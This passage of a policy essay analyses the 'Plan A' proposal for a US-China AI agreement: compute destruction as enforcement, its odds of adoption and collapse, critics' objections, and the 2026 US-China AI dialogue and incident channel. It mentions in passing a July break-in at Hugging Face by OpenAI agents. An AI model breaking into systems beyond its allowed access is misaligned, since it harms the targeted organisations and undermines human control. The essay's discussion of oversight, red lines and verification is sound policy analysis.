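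If factories are automated, a cheater could quickly replace its lost chips, so Davidson thinks its rival would have to destroy chip plants and robots too. Each government would then have to decide whether to accept losing most of its physical economy. Nvidia has already persuaded Washington to loosen controls on chip exports, and Davidson expects far stronger lobbying against the destruction.

China would have an extra reason to hesitate. In the scenario, it has 20% of the world's compute by 2040 and the United States has 35%. But countries would keep some chips in storage, out of their rivals' reach, in proportion to what they had before the deal. According to Forethought, the United States would own 80% of those stored chips and China 8%. Mutual destruction would therefore reduce China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth, so Beijing might fear that Washington would look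 for an excuse to use the safeguard.

Kokotajlo accepts that a government might not act. He imagines a new American president who favours AI, and companies that say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other countries think the companies are probably right, and they do not want to wreck the world economy, so the United States goes ahead. He argues that this would still be much better than the present race, because people would have had years to study the risks, and other countries would have destroyed the data centres if the danger had looked high.

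That answer depends on governments judging the danger correctly, and Kokotajlo's greatest fear about Plan A is that regulators will judge it badly. It also applies better to a president who has some evidence of safety than to one who only fears that a rival will go first.

Davidson suggests leaving the decision to very reliable AI systems, which would bomb the data centres as soon as they detected a violation. That would remove the hesitation, but also the last chance to catch a mistake. If such a system had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, it would have an almost 10% chance of destroying much of the world economy by accident within a decade. Friedman sees a similar danger even with people in charge. Unlike nuclear forces, these data centres could not survive a first strike, so a government that feared an attack would be under pressure to act before it lost them.

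### Building fewer chips in the first place

Davidson would rather the plan began the other way round, with governments banning new data centres and chip factories but letting AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal then collapsed, countries would need years to build the compute for the fastest kind of intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo called this "a very reasonable alternative" and said he would be very happy with it.

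He still prefers more compute, mainly because governments can take chips away but can't erase an algorithm, and because plentiful chips would let companies use safer designs that need more compute, such as models that reason in readable text.

Davidson agrees that larger models with readable reasoning are probably safer than smaller, more efficient ones whose reasoning people cannot follow. He would limit what covert projects could copy by favouring algorithms that need a great deal of compute and designing the software to run badly on other kinds of chip. He is not sure which approach is safer overall, but thinks it would be easier to change course after starting with software. If the models became too hard to understand, governments could allow more chips. If governments started with chips and then could not enforce the deal, they would have to persuade people to destroy enormously valuable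 property.

This is a good argument for building less compute at first. The main advantage Kokotajlo sees in chips is that a buildup can be reversed, but only if somebody is willing to destroy the chips. A ban on new data centres might be harder to negotiate, though, because it would give up some of the economic growth that makes Plan A attractive.

### Who decides what is too dangerous?

The critic who asked whether the plan amounted to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" also thought that the lack of a procedure for settling disputes would keep governments from signing. International agreements usually narrow what countries can fight about. The World Trade Organization, for example, has rules for settling trade disputes, so the outcome does not depend only on which country is stronger. Plan A has detailed rules for monitoring and destroying compute, but when the two governments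 disagree about a piece of research, they have only argument, pressure and threats.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this was deliberate. The countries would agree on openness and handle disputes as they arose, and he hopes they would gradually develop a more formal process run by experts. One author told the critic that the team had debated how much structure to propose and would gladly adopt a better design. The author thinks openness and the threat of destruction alone would be a great improvement on the present.

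A formal procedure would not remove the conflict. If both countries had a veto, they could deadlock, and if they did not, one might refuse to sign. But a procedure can determine what happens during a deadlock. Under Scher and colleagues' halt treaty, large training runs stay illegal unless both superpowers agree to change the rules. Under Plan A, a Chinese company could continue disputed research as long as the Chinese regulator approved and China could withstand the American response. Requiring a temporary stop while experts examined a dispute would shift the burden onto the company, but it would also let each country delay the other's research.

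Better procedures would help little if officials ignored the evidence. Another critic noticed that in the AI Futures Project's own stories of failure, the monitoring usually works but people explain the warnings away. Regulators defer to the companies, or leaders who want to go ahead convince themselves that a weak safety argument is good enough. Something like this happened in one of the project's war games about an AI race. AI systems at several companies warned that they probably could not align their successors and recommended a pause, but the players running the companies told them to go faster.

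Kokotajlo's remedy is again public research, which would let competitors argue against a company's request before the regulator. This should work when one company wants to take a risk that the others have avoided. It would work less well if all the leading companies wanted permission for the same thing, because none of them would gain from objecting. Independent scientists could still object, but they would have less influence.

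### The chances of adoption and collapse

Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project's authors gave the plan a 3–15% chance of happening. 80,000 Hours gives their range as 5–20% for Plan A or something like it. The figures may come from different dates or cover slightly different outcomes. Timewell found that the project was still correcting the scenario and its supplements in late September. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

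Friedman also reports that the project estimates a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 6.3% a year (1 − 0.52^(1/10)). A deal that began at the start of 2029 would then have a 23% chance of failing before 2033 and a further 25% chance of failing between 2033 and 2039. About half of the first decade's risk would therefore come in the later period, after compute had grown a hundredfold. At the same rate, a deal would have about a 4% chance of lasting 50 years.

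The risk would probably change over time. Kokotajlo expects regulators to make their worst mistakes early, before they have much experience, but the temptation to cheat might grow with the stock of compute. Assuming a constant rate is a reasonable simplification, though it could understate the risk early or late in the deal.

If both estimates are roughly right, there is between about a 2% and 10% chance that governments adopt such a deal and it survives its first decade in good order. Those low odds do not show that trying is a mistake, because whether a fragile deal is worth having depends mainly on how dangerous the race would be without it.

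Suppose the race has a 70% chance of ending in catastrophe, a lasting deal lowers this to 10%, and the deal has a 48% chance of failing. Even if every failed deal ended in catastrophe, the total risk with the deal would be 0.52 × 10% + 0.48 × 100% = 53%, which is still lower than the risk from the race. Now suppose the race has only a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and a lasting deal lowers this to 2%. If 20% of failed deals led to catastrophe, the total risk would be 10.6%, slightly higher than without a deal. Davidson also argues that the deal looks better to people who are more pessimistic about the race. He leans towards the plan, but would start with less compute.

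### Could Washington and Beijing want the same deal?

Friedman accepts that both countries have reason to fear uncontrolled AI, but argues that this shared interest does not mean they would accept the same deal. China would gain access to American algorithms, time to catch up, and a place near the frontier, which are the terms most likely to make Washington refuse. If the United States kept a decisive advantage, Beijing would see the agreement as a way to contain China. Inspections would not resolve this conflict, because they check whether a country is complying with a deal and do not give it a reason to agree to one.

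If the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed the new data centres, China would have all the published algorithms and far more compute relative to the United States than it has today. Davidson, who is sympathetic to the plan, fears that China could then win the race and that its leader could become a global dictator.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, collected dozens of objections in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Several commenters expected China to accept equality with the United States but reject any deal that kept it behind. Mowshowitz concedes that if they are right, there may be no terms both countries would accept, since even a wise American government would want a lot in return for equality. But he points out that peace treaties often look impossible until shortly before governments sign them, and that very capable AI would give both countries much more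 to gain from an agreement.

He also cites the COVID-19 pandemic. In January 2020 few people expected governments to close businesses, pay out trillions of dollars and tell people to stay at home. Within months many had done so. This is good evidence that frightened governments can act quickly, but weaker evidence that two rivals can reach a bargain, because each government could take those measures on its own.

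Kokotajlo's comparison with the Second World War is closer. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other, and Soviet spies penetrated the American atomic bomb project, yet hundreds of officials coordinated the war against Germany. He imagines American and Chinese officials working together on AI in the same way. But Germany had already attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, whereas governments would have to agree that AI threatened them before it did comparable damage.

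Even if both leaders wanted the deal, they would face obstacles in carrying it out. Friedman observes that private companies own most American data centres, Congress controls spending, courts would hear property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Beijing can direct companies and build infrastructure quickly, but is poorly suited to independent audits or honest disclosure of military-linked work. Friedman thinks the scenario assumes each country has the other's strengths. He adds that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would bargain over their part in the chip supply chain, making worldwide participation harder to secure than the scenario suggests.

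Mowshowitz usually answers such doubts by saying that critics should look for a better plan. That is a fair reply to people who expect superintelligence soon and offer no alternative, but it does not make Plan A more feasible. Friedman does offer an alternative. He would take narrower first steps, backed by concessions that countries can reverse and outside arbitrators for disputes. His approach would suit governments better if they had plenty of time. If AI able to replace the best researchers arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecast in its November 2026 update, the early steps might achieve little before the intelligence explosion begins.

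Much of the disagreement is about how capable AI will become. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote that he would side with the plan's critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to its authors if he expected superintelligence by 2030. He proposed that both camps agree now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or an engineered super-pandemic. People who thought these events unlikely would have little reason to refuse. Mowshowitz liked the idea but asked who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it, since AI developers have already passed many supposed red lines with little reaction.

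### What a scenario can show

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to using a scenario at all. He argues that a story fixes its assumptions early, so readers end up debating within a framework they might reject. Its author can easily choose assumptions that favour a particular outcome, and the amount of detail can make the result seem more coherent than it is. Stories also make it hard, he says, to distinguish what the author expects to happen from what the author wants.

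The AI Futures Project answered in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that writing a consistent scenario is very difficult. The team often found that an idea it liked conflicted with another part of the plan, and had to choose between them. It thinks most policy papers avoid this test by making no definite claims about the future. But it agreed that the scenario blurs the line between predictions and recommendations, and said it wished it had done better.

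Kokotajlo has since said readers should treat everything except the main recommendations as a prediction of what would follow from them. Some cases are still unclear. For example, Americans in the scenario receive a larger dividend from the AI economy than foreigners do. The dividend is a recommendation, but the larger payment to Americans is a guess about what politicians would accept, and Kokotajlo would eventually prefer equal payments.

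The project has a point about consistency, but a consistent story can still be very unlikely. If a plan needs ten things to go right, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the plan has about an 11% chance of success. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, replies in effect that most of the details are optional. According to thezvi, he thinks verification and strong transparency would achieve a good deal even if governments carried out the rest badly. The scenario is more persuasive as an argument for those two measures than as a sequence of events to aim for.

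Detail also makes a plan easier to criticise. Davidson could calculate how much faster an intelligence explosion might become only because the AI Futures Project had published yearly growth rates for compute. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts, suggested leaving out the dates because readers would fixate on them. Without dates, the mismatch between compute growth and the time available to respond would have been much harder to see.

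Krier would rather societies adapt by trial and error, as they have with earlier technologies, and take special precautions only against a narrow set of risks, such as engineered diseases. The project answers that Plan A would allow ten years of trial and error, whereas a race might allow a few months. That is a strong reply if an intelligence explosion is close. But Krier doubts that superintelligence will arrive in one sudden leap, so a more detailed scenario that assumes it will is unlikely to change his mind.

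The project's war games do not settle the dispute over feasibility either. Kokotajlo says that the roughly ten games based on Plan A have gone much better on average than the others, although in one the American president used well-aligned AI to become a dictator and divided the world with China's leader. All of these games began by assuming that Washington and Beijing had informally agreed to seek a deal. They can help show how such a deal might fail, but they provide no evidence that the two governments would agree to seek one.

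## What the two governments have agreed and refused

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, but they had accepted no inspections and no limits on development. The AI Futures Project's war games start from a later point, after the two governments have informally agreed to seek a deal. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They will probably meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

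### From Beijing to Washington

AI barely featured in the published results of the May summit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft orders, farm exports and rare earths, but not AI. According to The Wire China, the two delegations showed interest in AI "guardrails" and agreed to further talks between governments. American media reported, without official confirmation, that the summit agenda included unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by groups outside government.

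The next talks took place within the trade negotiations. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during economic talks in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

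Xi then made a state visit from 23 to 25 September, after which both governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Such a memorandum could matter if one country suspected the other of sabotaging its data centres.

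### One dialogue with two names

The U.S. and Chinese governments published almost the same sentences about AI, as the side-by-side comparison in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
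| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the American title does not mean that the two governments are negotiating over AI far more capable than humans. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) mentions no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

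Neither text defines an incident. It is also unclear what each government would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

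The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents shows why the definition matters. Washington could have treated it as a crime against one company, or as evidence that American AI could attack computers anywhere, including in China. Only the second interpretation would clearly warrant an alert.

People have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The channel might prevent some of the false alarms that make MAIM dangerous, since a government could explain an accident before its rival mistook it for an attack. But it relies on governments to report their own failures. A government whose companies had started an intelligence explosion would have little reason to call its rival, and might not know about the explosion if the companies hadn't told it.

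### Did the November exchange take place?

On 10 November, Bessent said the coming Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected officials to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xinhua's account does not mention a session of the AI dialogue or any result on testing.

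It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. The leaders did discuss AI, and neither September text specified a format, so either government could count that conversation as the exchange. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session or published anything from one.

Bessent announced one new result on 20 November, when he told CNBC that both presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account does not mention a military agreement, although Xi's remark about human control is compatible with one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

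A firmer precedent dates from November 2024, when both governments announced that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover far more military decisions, but so far it rests on only one government's word. It would also be hard to verify, because an outsider cannot tell whether an officer considered an AI's recommendation before approving it.

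If the understanding lasts, it would conflict with the end of Plan A, in which both countries give AI control of their nuclear weapons around 2040. They would have to renegotiate the understanding first.

### What Washington wants

The Trump administration wants to reduce the risk of accidents and misunderstandings without accepting rules that might slow American companies. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

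These objections rule out an international regulator more clearly than they rule out a deal between two countries. Under Plan A, for instance, each government would regulate its own companies. But Trump's reluctance about guardrails would count against this arrangement too.

Some former American officials support AI safety talks on national security grounds, arguing that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). China would presumably learn similar things about the United States, so this is a stronger reason to hold talks than to expect either side to be frank in them.

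The US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, placing new restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Nvidia's second-tier H200 remains the best chip China can buy with a licence. Bessent said that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

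Epoch AI's totals for China leave out rented chips, so the restrictions could widen the compute gap by more than those totals would show. The restrictions also make chips harder to use in a bargain. Bessent reported that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own supply, so an offer of more might gain Washington little anyway. Access to Nvidia's best chips would matter more to Beijing, but Washington has shown no sign of offering it.

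The dispute also extends to AI models. Before the May summit, the White House issued a memorandum accusing foreign groups, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models, meaning to train new models on their answers. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai cites the memorandum as a sign that American domestic pressure for tighter chip controls had not eased. Analysts told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that the latest controls would test the improvement in relations.

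American policy resembles the first half of the strategy that Aschenbrenner and Amodei recommend. The United States is trying to stay ahead of China and deny it chips, but has not offered it security or a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits.

### What Beijing wants

Chinese officials speak more favourably of international rules. On 28 September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for a fair system of global AI governance with the United Nations at its centre, and said China was ready to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. China had proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in July 2025.

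In November, a reporter asked the ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. According to the business news service Yicai, spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive blocs around it. Her objection would apply equally to Amodei's coalition of democracies and to Forethought's project, which China could join only as a junior member.

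The United States likes China's preferred forum least, so direct talks are the main arrangement both governments accept. Even in those talks, China has asked for coordination and human control of AI without saying what it would give up in return. A government could sincerely support human control and still build more capable systems as fast as it could.

Neither Xinhua's list of the September results nor its report from Shenzhen mentions sabotage, a decisive lead or a slowdown. Governments rarely discuss sabotage in summit statements, so the omission does not prove indifference. But it is consistent with Mazarr's report that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest. Officials who hold that view would see little need for MAIM's threats and would not want to concede much for a halt.

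Some Chinese scientists are more worried than their government appears to be. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, joined Chinese and Western colleagues in Beijing to propose red lines for AI. One would forbid any system from copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw a similar red line at fully autonomous AI research. But the scientists wanted governments to agree on such limits and did not propose sabotage as the penalty for crossing them.

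### Which parts of the proposals the governments have adopted

The incident channel is the only specific measure from the published plans that both governments have accepted. Scher and colleagues include hotlines among the early steps towards their draft halt treaty. The governments have not said they took the idea from that draft, and hotlines are an old idea in diplomacy.

| Proposed measure | Main supporters | Position in early December 2026 |
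|---|---|---|
| Hotline for incidents | Scher and colleagues | Agreed in September, but with no published rules |
| Common tests for dangerous abilities | Friedman | Bessent expects officials to compare methods, with no published result |
| Notice of large training runs | Scher and colleagues, Friedman | Not agreed |
| Visits to data centres | Supporters of most of the plans | Not agreed |
| Limits on training or capability | Scher and colleagues, AI Futures Project | Not agreed, and Trump is reluctant |
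| Agreed red lines for sabotage | Hendrycks and colleagues | Not agreed |
| Joint laboratory | Goldstein and Salib | Not agreed |
| Security and benefits in return for limits | Aschenbrenner, Amodei | Washington has made no such offer |

The hotline is also the easiest item in the table to accept, because it gives neither country access to the other's data centres and leaves both free to develop whatever they like. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said that both sides may want to build trust by starting with something relatively easy, but he was talking about farm trade, which he contrasted with AI and chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

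### What should the talks be for?

American think tanks disagree about what the dialogue should try to achieve. The Brookings Institution favours a modest technical exchange, arguing that specialists can make progress on shared dangers if they set aside wider political disputes. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* draws on the two countries' AI meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, but China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade.

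The new dialogue could easily go the same way. Its first session took place within trade talks led by a treasury secretary and a vice-premier, and chip controls are one of Beijing's main complaints. Sending engineers to a separate meeting would help, but they could not settle a dispute about chips. A better exchange of test results would not slow either country's AI development, but it is still worth having, because governments that measure danger differently will struggle to agree on any later limit.

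The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the dialogue to prepare for verification. Its proposal assumes that the lack of trustworthy monitoring tools is an obstacle to a deal, and that governments can start removing that obstacle before they want a deal. Friedman objects that inspections give neither government a reason to sign. That is true, but if a government found a reason in 2027, it would still have to wait a year or two for most of the equipment. American engineers cannot decide alone what Chinese inspectors would accept as proof, so IFP's proposal makes good use of talks that are happening anyway.

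The Center for American Progress goes further and proposes talks on the pace of development. Such talks make sense only if both governments might prefer to slow down, provided each could expect the other to do the same. The strongest objection is that the Trump administration does not want guardrails, and that the leading country has the least reason to ask for a slowdown.

Talks on the pace of AI development might still show whether Beijing would accept limits and what it would want in return. If Washington waited until it was frightened to begin talks, it would avoid some political embarrassment now, but negotiators would have to start from nothing, perhaps during an intelligence explosion.

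The National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank in Virginia, rejects the whole approach, arguing that China would cheat and that AI is unsuited to arms control. The second objection is strong for software, because inspectors cannot count algorithms the way they count missiles and warships. It is weaker against limits on large data centres, at least until better algorithms make those limits less effective.

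A deal can be worth making even if China is likely to cheat. In the assurance game, the United States gets 6 points if both countries hold back, 4 if it alone races, 2 if both race, and nothing if it holds back while China races. Suppose the United States thinks there is an 80% chance that China will cheat. Racing is then worth 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 points. Let d be the chance that inspectors catch the cheating early enough for the United States to resume the race on equal terms and get 2 points. The deal is then worth 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2d = 1.2 + 1.6d points, which is more than 2.4 if d is above 75%.

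A deal can therefore be worth signing with a country that will probably cheat, but only if inspections are good. Today's tools could not reliably find a small hidden project. If Washington were certain that China would cheat, even perfect inspections would only get the United States the 2 points it could have had by racing. If the prisoner's dilemma describes the situation better, the deal would also need penalties. The United States would then have a reason to cheat too, and Chinese negotiators could raise the same objection about Washington.
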